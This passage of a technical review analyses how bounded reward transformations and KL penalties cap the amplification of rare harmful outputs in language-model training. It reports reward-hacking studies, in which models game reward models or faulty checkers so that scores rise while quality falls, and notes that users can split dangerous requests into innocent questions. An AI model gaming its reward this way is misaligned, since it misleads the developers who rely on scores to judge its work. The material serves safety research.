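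Training for several attempts hardly changes the cap. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, replace the expected reward in the objective with the expected highest reward among k samples. For rank rewards they solve for the optimal policy exactly, and its largest ratio is C + 1/β, where the constant C satisfies

∫₀¹ du / (C + u^k/β) = 1

The integrand is at most 1/C, so C cannot exceed 1. At β = 0.1, the cap is therefore between 10 and 11 for every k. When k = 1, the cap reduces to the QRPO formula.

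#### Ties

A checker that only passes or fails responses produces many ties, so the ranks are not uniform. Suppose a fraction q of reference responses pass. QRPO defines a response's rank as the fraction of reference responses that score no higher, so a pass has rank 1 and a fail has rank 1 − q. The difference is only q, so a rare success gets hardly any extra reward. At β = 0.1, a pass becomes 2.3 times as likely if q is 10%, but only 1.01 times as likely if q is 0.1%. This keeps the harmful reply unlikely, but it also makes the method useless for teaching a model to solve hard problems. The cap of 10 still holds, because counting ties this way can only raise Z.

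It fails under another common convention, which gives tied responses the average of their ranks. A fail has rank (1 − q)/2 and a pass has rank 1 − q/2, so the difference is always ½. A pass becomes 9.4 times as likely at q = 10%, 129 times at q = 0.1%, and 148 times if only the harmful reply passes. An average rank is a win probability that counts a tie as half a win, so the win-probability cap applies instead.

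For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating how often the reference policy produces each value and computing Z from those frequencies.

#### Estimating ranks from a few samples

In practice the developer estimates a response's rank by comparing it with n sampled reference responses. The estimate can take only n + 1 values, and it is 1 for every response that beats the whole sample. With 20 samples, a response with a true rank of 0.99 has an 82% chance of getting an estimated rank of 1.

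With one sample, the estimated rank is 1 for responses that score at least as well as the sampled one and 0 for the rest. Let q be the share of reference responses in the first group. The exact tilt then multiplies the probability of each response in that group by the pass/fail ratio from earlier. Since q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of this ratio over many prompts is (1/β)/(1 − exp(−1/β)), which is exactly the cap for true ranks. But the ratio varies greatly between prompts. At β = 0.1, it exceeds 100 on about 1% of prompts and 1,000 on about 0.1%.

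QRPO's targets avoid these extremes because QRPO doesn't tilt by the estimated ranks and renormalise. Instead, for each training response, it divides the estimated rank by β and subtracts the log of the theoretical Z to get a target for the log ratio. No estimated rank exceeds 1, so no target ratio exceeds 10, however poor the estimate. But the targets for a prompt may not form a valid probability distribution, in which case the trained policy cannot match them all.

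Low temperatures magnify the effect of errors in the estimated rank. If a response's true rank is 0.9, an estimate from 20 reference samples has a standard error of 0.067. An error of that size changes the response's weight by a factor of about 2 at β = 0.1 and about five billion at β = 0.003. Ordering the top responses reliably at low temperatures therefore takes many more reference samples.

#### What ranks leave out

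Ranking discards the distance between scores. Tilting by rank favours the harmful reply, which scores 8, over an ordinary response that scores 3 by only about 1%. Ranking also stretches small differences to a fixed scale even when they are only noise, as does dividing by a separate standard deviation for each prompt.

Ranks also don't show how good the outputs for a prompt are overall, since the best of a set of wrong answers has the same rank as the best of a set of right ones. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* observes that when a reward is already comparable across prompts, as test accuracy is, using ranks optimises relative performance on each prompt instead of average accuracy.

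As a model improves, most of its responses get ranks near 1 under the original reference policy. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy and repeating the training. If the developer keeps the original ranks, two rounds at β = 0.1 can multiply a response's probability by at most 20. If the developer recomputes the ranks under the new reference, the second round can multiply the top response's probability by 10 again, for a total factor of 100. Four rounds with recomputed ranks could raise the harmful reply's probability from one in a million to 1%.

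### Two-level rewards

The smallest possible set of rewards has two levels, one for scores above a threshold and one for scores below it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, among all rewards between 0 and a limit B, a two-level reward gives the tilted policy the highest expected utility for the user. The paper treats alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. The developer, who knows the user's utility function, chooses the reward, and the language model responds with the tilted policy for that reward.

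Their motivating example has two responses to a political question. The base model gives a left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1, and the user assigns them utilities of 1 and 2. Using those utilities as rewards at β = 1 raises the neutral answer's probability only to 23%, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the biased base model. Exaggerating the user's preference with rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%, which increases the user's expected utility from 1.23 to 1.69.

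The theorem extends this to any number of responses. The optimal reward is B for every response whose utility exceeds a threshold m, and 0 for every response below it. (The reward exactly at the threshold does not matter.) A short calculation shows why. Raising the reward of response y slightly changes the user's expected utility at the rate

π(y) · (utility of y − average utility under π) / β

This is positive for every response better than the policy's average and negative for every worse one. The developer should therefore raise the scores of the better responses to B and lower those of the worse ones to 0. The threshold m must equal the resulting policy's average utility, and exactly one value of m does.

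If a fraction q of reference responses exceed the threshold, the cap is the pass/fail ratio again:

exp(B/β) / (1 − q + q · exp(B/β))

The multiplier on an output's probability approaches 1/q as B/β grows. In the political example, q is 0.1, so the limit is 10, and the neutral answer becomes 6.9 times as likely. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, a threshold at the 85th percentile gives a multiplier of 6.67, almost exactly the limit of 1/0.15.

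The user's optimal threshold is much higher than that. With normal scores, it lies 3.26 standard deviations above the mean, and only one response in 1,800 exceeds it. The tilted policy makes each of those responses about 1,660 times as likely, including the harmful reply if it scores that high by mistake. The theorem does not protect against this, because it assumes that the scores are the user's true utilities. The limit B is the only safeguard in the game, and the optimal threshold uses as much of it as possible.

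Estimating the threshold from a small sample unintentionally makes it milder. The researchers sample 10 responses per prompt. At exp(B/β) = 22,026, the estimated threshold would be just below the highest of the 10 scores, which is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest ratio would be about 15.

A two-level reward depends only on which side of the threshold a response's score falls. Wang, Lin and colleagues consider this too sensitive in practice, since a small change in score can flip the reward and many different responses receive the same one. They use B · sigmoid(α · (score − m)) instead, where α sets the steepness. At α = 0 the reward is constant and tilting has no effect, and as α grows the reward approaches the hard threshold. Responses above m earn at least B/2, so for any α the ratio is at most exp(B/(2β))/q. For B = 1 and β = 0.1 this bound is 148/q,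 much looser than the hard threshold's 1/q.

### The five transformations compared

The strength of optimisation at a given β depends on the transformation, so the last column of the table gives the average raw score under the tilted policy, which starts from 0 under the reference policy. In four of the rows this average rises to about 1.5, but the factor by which the harmful reply is amplified ranges from 6.7 to 35. The hard threshold does best on this comparison because, among all policies whose ratios never exceed some number M, the one with the highest average score gives the ratio M to the top 1/M of responses and removes the rest.

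| Reward | Possible values | Cap at β = 0.1 | Harmful reply's ratio | Its new probability | Average raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | no useful limit | 1,000,000 (trivial) | about 1,000,000 | above 99.9999% | 8.0 |
| Sigmoid, median reference | 0 to 1 | 297 | 26 | 0.0026% | 1.50 |
| Log-sigmoid, median reference | below 0 | 2,048 | 34 | 0.0034% | 1.71 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile | below 0 | 6,827 | 276 | 0.028% | 2.33 |
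| Win probability | 0 to 1 | 148 | 35 | 0.0035% | 1.46 |
| Rank | 0 to 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.0010% | 1.50 |
| Threshold at the 85th percentile | 0 or 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.0007% | 1.55 |
| Threshold that is optimal for the user | 0 or 1 | 1,660 | 1,660 | 0.17% | 3.26 |

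## What training runs with bounded rewards show

The caps in the previous sections hold for exact tilted policies, which real training only approximates, so experiments are needed to show whether a bounded reward produces a better model. Fu and colleagues ran the fullest comparison and found that some bounded rewards did far better than raw scores. At the temperature they used, however, the range bound is far too high to explain the difference.

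### One model trained with six rewards

Fu and colleagues made their reference policy by fine-tuning Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They also trained a reward model, which picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. They then ran PPO once for each version of the reward, with each run making one pass through about 33,000 examples.

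DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, was the judge. It compared each trained model's answers with the reference policy's on the instruction benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, and graded answers from 0 to 10 on the two-turn benchmark MT-Bench. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the effect of answer length on the judge.

| Reward used in PPO | Limits on the reward | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score | Average answer length |
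|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | none | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardised | none | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped at one running standard deviation | above and below | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile | above only | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Min-max | above and below | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Centred sigmoid | above and below | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

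A win rate near zero means that training ruined the model. In one run with raw scores, a user asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, and the model replied with a string of grand technical words that meant almost nothing. This failure is called *reward hacking*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls.

The 70-point gap between the sigmoid and the raw score applies to the end of the run. Fu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints per run and concede that the sigmoid has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the developer no longer has to stop training at just the right moment. When the researchers extended training to a second epoch, the min-max model got worse while the sigmoid model held steady.

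### Why the range bound does not explain the gains

The runs in the table used a KL coefficient of 0.005. With a reward between 0 and 1, the range bound is exp(200), or about 7 × 10⁸⁶. Averaging the sigmoid over many reference responses would lower the bound to exp(100), which is still too large to constrain the probability of an output that starts at one in a million.

In the running example, the sigmoid gives little protection when β is low. With normally distributed scores and the median as the reference score, it kept the harmful reply's probability at 0.0026% at β = 0.1, but the same calculation gives about 18% at β = 0.005. A rank reward would still limit the probability to 0.02% at the lower β.

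Whether the reward was bounded did not fully determine how well training went. Clipping bounds the reward on both sides, and it produced the worst model in the table. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted three points to the right, which has the same range of 0 to 1 as the successful one. Its win rate rose slowly at first, and reward hacking followed. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models and leaves the score unbounded, reached a length-controlled win rate of 60.7%.

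The clipping result is weak evidence against ceilings in general, because the ceiling used followed a running mean and so rose with the scores. A ceiling fixed at the starting level would have limited amplification to a factor of about 6 if the scores were normally distributed.

Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem in 2023 when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with PPO. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made no visible difference. Standardising them and clipping at 0.3 steadied training for a while, but the warning signs kept growing, and the researchers concluded that longer training would end in the same collapse. Only a penalty on KL divergence or a bonus for varied output kept training stable for long. This is consistent with the theory, since without the KL penalty, a policy that always gives the harmful reply is optimal as long as that reply earns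 the maximum reward.

A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the successful rewards weakened the optimisation. The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so it shrinks differences between raw scores at least fourfold, and β = 0.005 acts like 0.02 or more. Min-max scaling divides by the observed spread, so if scores span ten points, the same β acts like 0.05. A stronger penalty also helped in Fu and colleagues' runs, where raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate.

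A fair test would compare rewards at equal strength of optimisation. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues came close to this in 2024 by training models at many KL coefficients and comparing win rates at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. The log-sigmoid beat the raw score at every level of divergence, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, according to two judges. One judge had learned from the same preference data as the reward model, so the two may share some errors. These results suggest that weaker optimisation can't fully explain the log-sigmoid's advantage.

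They also tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Centring alone changed nothing, as the theory predicts, and the log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw score. Fu and colleagues got higher win rates from centred functions than from uncentred ones, and found that one reference response per prompt was enough.

The log-sigmoid did much worse in Fu and colleagues' comparison, where its win rate was slightly below the reference policy's. They used a KL coefficient about a quarter of the smallest one Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used for helpfulness, so the two results don't conflict.

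### The critic as an alternative explanation

Fu and colleagues' own explanation is that very large rewards make PPO's critic hard to train. PPO weights each response by how far its reward exceeds the critic's prediction, so poor predictions make the updates erratic. In their runs, the critic's error was smaller and steadier with the sigmoid than with raw scores.

They support this with a theorem: if every per-step reward has an absolute value below 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They use γ = 0.999, which makes the limit one million. That limit is too loose to explain anything, though a single reward between 0 and 1 does have a small variance, at most ¼.

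The standardised run is a problem for this account because that model collapsed too, even though standardised rewards have a variance of about 1 as long as the running statistics keep up. The running mean may have caused the collapse, since it changes the reward for the same text during training and so changes the values the critic has to predict. No run tests this separately.

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues varied the base model and the training algorithm, using dialogues from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. Besides PPO, they used advantage actor–critic (A2C), a simpler algorithm that also has a critic, and GRPO, which does not. The judge this time was GPT-5-nano. Two of the researchers judged 200 of the same comparisons, and their win rates for the sigmoid-trained model were 70% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

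| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | raw declines, sigmoid keeps improving | raw falls to 40%, sigmoid near 74% | both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | raw falls to zero, sigmoid stable | raw falls to zero, sigmoid improves slightly | both decline slightly late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | raw collapses, sigmoid stays above 60% | both stable | raw falls to 52%, sigmoid ends near 62% |
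| Qwen3-4B-Base | both improve | both stable | raw 84%, sigmoid 81% |

With a critic, training on raw scores failed in five of eight cases, while training with the sigmoid never failed. Without a critic, the sigmoid clearly helped in one of four cases. This favours the critic explanation, but Llama3.1-8B shows the opposite pattern, with a clear gain from the sigmoid under GRPO, which has no critic, and none under A2C, which has one.

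Some of the failures also look like broken training rather than successful optimisation of a bad reward. When Gemma2-2B collapsed under A2C, the reward model's score first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is ordinary reward hacking. The score then dropped to about 1.7. Tilting always raises the average reward, so a policy whose score is falling sharply is moving away from the tilted policy, and an amplification cap doesn't apply to that kind of failure.

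A second possible cause of the weaker effect under GRPO is that its standardisation undoes the sigmoid transformation. When the scores are close to the reference score, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, so standardising the transformed scores gives almost the same advantages as standardising the raw ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO could separate the two causes. Like GRPO, it has no critic, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

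According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), GRPO and similar algorithms have become the usual choice. The paper argues that GRPO's standardisation ignores how reliable a score is, and so pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model is least certain about.

### Evidence that a limit on reward helps

When Fu and colleagues capped the reward at a fixed ceiling, using min(r, 5.0), the policy got lower scores from the reward model and higher win rates from the judge. Lower ceilings strengthened both effects. The 1/q argument applies to a fixed ceiling even at β = 0.005, so an amplification cap could plausibly have mattered in these runs. Calculating that cap requires the fraction of reference responses that score at least 5, which the paper does not give. The runs also used PPO's critic, so we can't tell from them which mechanism was at work.

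Wang, Lin and colleagues offer cleaner evidence, because their experiment did not train the policy or use a critic. They used a decoding method called ARGS, which scores each of the most probable next tokens at every step and chooses the one with the highest score. The score is the token's log probability plus the reward of the text so far divided by β. They applied ARGS to Qwen3-8B at four temperatures from 2 to 0.5, and GPT-4 compared the answers to 300 prompts with those of the unsteered model.

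With raw rewards, lowering the temperature raised scores, but the share of comparisons the steered model won or tied fell below 40%. Capping the reward per token at 5 or 2 lowered the scores and raised that share. With a cap of 2, the researchers saw no reward hacking even at β = 0.5.

High scores can therefore do damage without a critic. However, a ceiling of 2 is strict. Unsteered answers from the same model and dataset averaged a reward of 2.76 in the main experiments, so many candidate tokens probably reached the ceiling and tied. When tokens tie, ARGS picks the one with the highest probability under the original model, so the ceiling may have worked largely by turning off the steering.

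Fu and colleagues give an independent reason to distrust high scores. They converted scores into predicted preferences over a reference response and compared these with the judge's actual win rates. The two rose together up to a predicted preference of about 0.8, which corresponds to a raw score only 1.39 above the reference's. Beyond that, higher scores predicted quality poorly. The sigmoid reward can still rise by up to 0.2 in this range, which at β = 0.005 can multiply relative odds by up to exp(40).

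Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that with a second decoding method, controlled decoding, a plain ceiling lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, barely above the unsteered model's 2.95. With ARGS, the ceiling made almost no difference. But the average comes from the same reward model that guided the decoding, so a ceiling tends to lower it whether or not the answers get worse. Standardised rewards gave an average of 2.65, lower than both the ceiling and the unsteered model.

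### Rank rewards compared with other methods

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO, their method for training on ranks, with three others. REBEL fits differences between raw rewards, DPO learns from preferences, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for length. They trained 225 models with each method and used validation data to choose the best. The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates were:

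| Starting model and dataset | QRPO | REBEL | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 40.7% | 42.1% | 44.0% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

QRPO did best or tied for best in every row. REBEL, the only other method that used the size of the rewards, scored 4 to 10 points lower. REBEL learns from pairs of responses and QRPO from single ones, so this comparison doesn't directly test ranks against raw scores.

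The coding results suggest that at least part of QRPO's lead comes from something other than a bounded reward. The reward in those runs was the share of test cases a program passed, which already lies between 0 and 1. QRPO still beat REBEL, with an average pass rate of 32.7% against 26.1%. DPO reached 30.2%.

QRPO also showed little *length bias*, the tendency of trained models to favour long answers. Ranking doesn't explain this either, because REBEL showed equally little with raw rewards. Matrenok and colleagues attribute it to the reward model, which its developers designed to ignore length.

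### Reward hacking with pass/fail rewards

Training can go badly wrong even when the reward has only two possible values. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports GRPO runs with a faulty checker that either accepts or rejects an answer. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of test answers, up from 69.5%, while the share of answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions.

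The tilted policy keeps accepted answers in their original proportions, so it would not do this. On a prompt with these average figures, raising acceptance to 99.4% by tilting would raise correctness to about 44% and make wrong but accepted answers 1.4 times as likely. In the actual runs, the share of wrong but accepted answers grew by a factor of 2.5, while correct answers became 14 times rarer even though they earned the full reward.

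*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points to one reason for the difference. The formula for tilting treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so what it learns on one prompt changes its answers to others. In one set of experiments, a shared policy ended with 5% to 100% hacked answers, depending on the setting, while separate policies for each prompt never hacked more than the base model did.

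A stronger KL penalty pulled the shared policy back towards the base model's mix of correct and hacked answers. This helps only if that mix is better than what training would otherwise produce. In a setting where sharing happened to suppress hacking, raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Rare outputs

None of these comparisons measured how much more likely a particular rare output became. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues came closest by counting how often answers had two features that the reward model scored highly, list formatting and advice to consult a professional. Training on raw scores made both more common, and using the log-sigmoid greatly reduced the increase. But these features were easy to find because they had become frequent in the trained models' answers.

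*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) deals with rare outputs that the reward model correctly scores low. One of its baselines lowers bad scores further. According to the paper, this should help little in the long run, because training soon stops sampling the bad outputs and then can't make them any rarer. The harmful reply in the running example has a high score, so a penalty on low scores would not affect it.

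Win rates would not reveal such a reply either. Suppose training raised its probability on every test prompt from one in a million to one in a thousand. If the model answered each of the 256 prompts in Fu and colleagues' test set once, there would be a 77% chance that the reply never appeared, and a single appearance would change the win rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

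## Choosing the temperature and reading the cap as a limit on harm

An amplification cap limits a ratio, but a developer usually cares about the probability of harm. Given the harmful event's probability ε under the reference policy and the highest probability δ that the developer will tolerate after training, the range bound gives the smallest temperature that keeps the event's probability at or below δ.

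### The smallest safe temperature

Tilting multiplies the odds of any event by at most exp(R/β). The event stays within the tolerance if this factor is no larger than the tolerated odds divided by the reference odds. Solving for β gives

β ≥ R / log( [δ/(1 − δ)] / [ε/(1 − ε)] )

For small probabilities, the denominator is close to log(δ/ε). Suppose the reference policy produces the event once in a billion responses, the developer tolerates it once in 10,000, and rewards range from 0 to 1. The odds may grow by a factor of 100,010, whose logarithm is 11.513, so β must be at least 0.087. The harmful reply in the running example has a reference probability of one in a million, so the same tolerance allows only a hundredfold increase and β must be at least 0.217. If δ is no higher than ε, no temperature gives a guarantee.

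The limit grows linearly with ε but exponentially with the range R, so mistakes in these two inputs have very different consequences. If the true ε is ten times the assumed one, the event can become ten times as likely as the developer intended. At β = 0.087, a true R of 1.1 instead of 1 more than triples the limit.

Any valid cap can replace exp(R/β) in this calculation, and a tighter cap allows a lower temperature. If the reference policy's mean reward on the prompt is 0.6, the cap is exp(0.4/β), and β = 0.035 is enough for the one-in-a-billion event. If 1% of reference responses reach a fixed maximum reward, the cap is 100 at every temperature. Rank rewards give a cap of about 1/β.

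### Temperatures in use

The table shows the range bound for rewards between 0 and 1, with the highest probability it allows for two events.

| β | exp(1/β) | Event starting at one in a billion | Event starting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a billion | 2.7 in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.0022% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 33% | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | almost 100% | almost 100% |

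(Chatbots often have another setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they pick each token. It is separate from β.)

Few developers train at β = 1. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses it as a stress test and gives 0.04 as a more typical value when a program checks the answers. At 0.04 the range bound is 72 billion, so the probability of a one-in-a-billion event could rise to 98.6%. For RLHF, *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports runs at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried three settings and found that 0.03 worked best. At that value, exp(1/β) is 3 × 10¹⁴.

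Some training runs use a much lower β. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, lowers β from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to 0 in a single run, and gets about 2% better accuracy than with no penalty. *AGPO* (2026) compares 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on mathematics problems and settles on 0. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also settles on 0, on the grounds that the penalty can hurt when the reward is exact. Without a KL penalty, the range bound doesn't apply and only the trivial cap 1/p remains.

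These temperatures are not strictly comparable, because the cap depends on R/β and the reward range R differs between projects. The value 0.04 comes from GRPO, which standardises rewards, so the range bound for raw rewards does not hold there. Still, most of these temperatures are too low for the range bound to rule out much.

Whether a low temperature is reasonable depends on how far the developer can trust the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When a program checked the answers, test accuracy was 72.9% without the KL penalty and 72.4% with it, though the penalty lowered a smaller model's accuracy by about eight points. When a small language model judged the answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's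 accuracy was 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it. Penalising large gradients instead of KL worked better in all these settings, but that method does not limit any output's amplification ratio.

### How caps combine

So far, one reward has tilted one response once. Real systems often repeat or stack these steps, and the caps then multiply.

#### Tokens

Some methods tilt each token's probability as the model writes. Wang, Lin and colleagues analyse the case where the value used to tilt each token lies between 0 and B. Each token's amplification ratio is then at most exp(B/β). A response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so for T tokens it is at most exp(TB/β). With B = 1 and 500 tokens, keeping the one-in-a-billion event below one in 10,000 would require a β of at least 43.

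In their experiments with ARGS, β was 2 and B was as high as 15, which allows an exponent of 960 for a 128-token response. They also chose the top-scoring token at each step instead of sampling, so even that limit does not apply to the outputs they tested.

The exponent need not grow with length if the token values all come from one reward for the finished response. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* studies tilting each token by its advantage, meaning how much choosing that token changes the expected final reward. In plain text generation, the advantages along a response add up to its final reward minus the reference policy's mean reward m. By Jensen's inequality, each token's normaliser is at least 1. The response's ratio is therefore at most exp((r_max − m)/β), the same cap as for tilting whole responses, although the two methods generally produce different policies.

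This argument holds only if the advantages are exact. If each advantage estimate can be wrong by up to e, the errors over T tokens can add 2Te/β to the exponent. With errors of 0.01 over 500 tokens, they can add 10/β, ten times the contribution of a reward that ranges from 0 to 1.

#### Rewards

The range of a weighted sum of rewards is at most the sum of the individual ranges, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Ackermann and colleagues describe a common case with one reward for a correct answer and another for its format. If each runs from 0 to 1 and the developer adds them, the range bound at β = 0.1 rises from 22,026 to 485 million. Averaging them keeps it at 22,026. The true range can be smaller than the sum if no response can do well on both, but a developer would have to show this.

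#### Rounds

Resetting the reference policy to the latest model loosens the cap relative to the original model, as in the earlier two-round example. Ackermann and colleagues show that the ideal result of i rounds with the same reward and temperature β is the same as that of one round at β/i, so the cap is exp(iR/β).

Developers still have a good reason to use resets. In the same group's summarisation experiments, resets raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and lowering β with a fixed reference did not match this. But a guarantee relative to the original model then requires a higher temperature. With ten rounds, the smallest safe temperature for the one-in-a-billion event rises from 0.087 to 0.87. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* goes further and measures the penalty from whichever recent checkpoint generated the data, with no separate reference model. After hundreds of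 checkpoints, the product of the caps is far too large to be useful.

#### Samples

If each response is harmful with probability at most δ, then at least one of N responses is harmful with probability at most Nδ. The same factor of N applies when a system samples N responses from the tilted model and shows only the best, so the cap for the shown response is N·exp(R/β).

The number of users matters in the same way. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produce one harmful output a day on average. A tolerance of one in 10,000 would allow 100 a day. δ is therefore better derived from the acceptable number of harmful outputs. One a day from a million relevant prompts means δ = 10⁻⁶, which requires a β of at least 0.145 for the one-in-a-billion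 event.

Suppose a developer adds two rewards of range 1, trains for three rounds and shows the best of ten samples. The cap is then 10·exp(6/β), so β must be at least 0.65 to keep the probability of the one-in-a-billion event below one in 10,000.

### What the cap leaves open

A cap on amplification limits only the harm that training adds. If the reference policy already gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, the cap allows the trained policy to do the same.

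Such answers are more common than ordinary tests suggest. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. For many requests, then, ε is probably around one in 10,000 or higher. At β = 0.1, the range bound would allow a one-in-10,000 event to reach a probability of 69%.

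Very small values of ε are hard to confirm, because n harmless samples show only that ε is below about 3/n. Confirming that ε is below one in a billion for a single prompt takes about three billion harmless samples.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They add a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, is an unbiased estimate of ε. The method can measure probabilities near one in 10,000 with 500 samples. But if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate will usually be too low. They checked their results against 10,000 ordinary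 samples per request, which is too few to test accuracy at one in a million, let alone one in a billion.

Even a precise estimate covers only one prompt, and the same researchers found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows that the highest probability found among a set of prompts grows predictably with the number of prompts, and uses this to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many prompts as were tested. A developer could use such a forecast as ε, but it may not hold against an adversary, who searches for the worst prompt instead of writing typical ones.

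### The same guarantee in copyright

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses a cap of this form to limit the chance that a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. For each work, the paper compares the model with a "safe" model trained without access to that work. The model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model. The probability of producing anything similar to the work is then also at most 2^k times the safe model's.

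This is an amplification cap with the safe model as the reference policy. A range bound of 22,026 corresponds to k = 14.4. The guarantee is strong when the safe model's probability of reproducing a long text is extremely small. Reward tilting usually has no such reference, because a reference policy is not safe by definition, and the model before reward optimisation may have been trained on plenty of dangerous material.

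Vyas and colleagues discuss a prompt that contains a whole text and asks the model to print it. Even the safe model would comply, so the guarantee holds but doesn't prevent the copying. They consider this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor when a user pastes in a copyrighted work. The gap is more worrying for harmful outputs, because a prompt that makes the reference policy likely to comply makes ε large, and the cap then puts no useful limit on harm.

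*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that near access-free models can still let users copy training data word for word. One proof combines the answers to many prompts. Suppose a safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, while the trained model gives the correct bit of a secret text 55% of the time. No answer is more than 1.1 times as likely as under the safe model, but a user who asks for the same bit 1,000 times and takes the majority answer will almost always get it right. Cohen shows that, for any k above zero, some model lets a user recover its entire training set this way.

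The cap applies to one reply at a time. If a user asks m questions, the cap for the whole transcript is exp(mR/β). Someone who divides a dangerous procedure into innocent-looking questions can therefore get much more help than the cap for one reply suggests.

Cohen's other proof uses the fact that the main algorithm from Vyas and colleagues guarantees a different k for each prompt. With one contrived training method, the resulting model is certain to output a copyrighted work when the prompt describes only the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. For that prompt, k is too large to give a useful limit. The range bound avoids this problem if R and β are the same for all prompts. The sharper caps still have it because they depend on the mean reward or the share of high-scoring responses, which may differ greatly between tested and untested prompts.

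Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings, because both proofs rely on models constructed to fail. The alternative definition in the same paper applies to what a user has obtained after any number of prompts. A similar definition for harm would set ε and δ for whole sessions instead of single replies.

### The cost to rare good outputs

The cap applies equally to harmful and useful outputs. Suppose the reference policy finds a correct proof once in a billion attempts. At β = 0.087, tilting cannot raise the proof's probability above one in 10,000. For the proof to appear half the time, β would have to be 0.048 or lower. At that temperature, the range bound would also allow an equally rare harmful output to reach 50%.

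A reward that scores the proof high and the harmful output low would raise the proof's probability relative to the harmful output's at any temperature. The cap protects against errors in the reward, so its drawbacks are greatest when the reward is accurate. Dropping the KL penalty therefore makes more sense for mathematics with an exact checker than for a chatbot with a learned reward model.

### Adding a chi-squared penalty

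If no temperature is both safe enough and low enough for useful training, the developer can change the penalty. Huang and colleagues add the χ² (chi-squared) divergence to the KL divergence and give both the same weight β. The χ² divergence is half the average of (ρ − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, where ρ is each response's amplification ratio.

At the optimum, raising any output's ratio further must cost as much as it gains. This gives a condition for each penalty, where λ is the same number for every response to a prompt:

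KL alone: β · log ρ = r − λ

KL plus χ²: β · (ρ + log ρ) = r − λ

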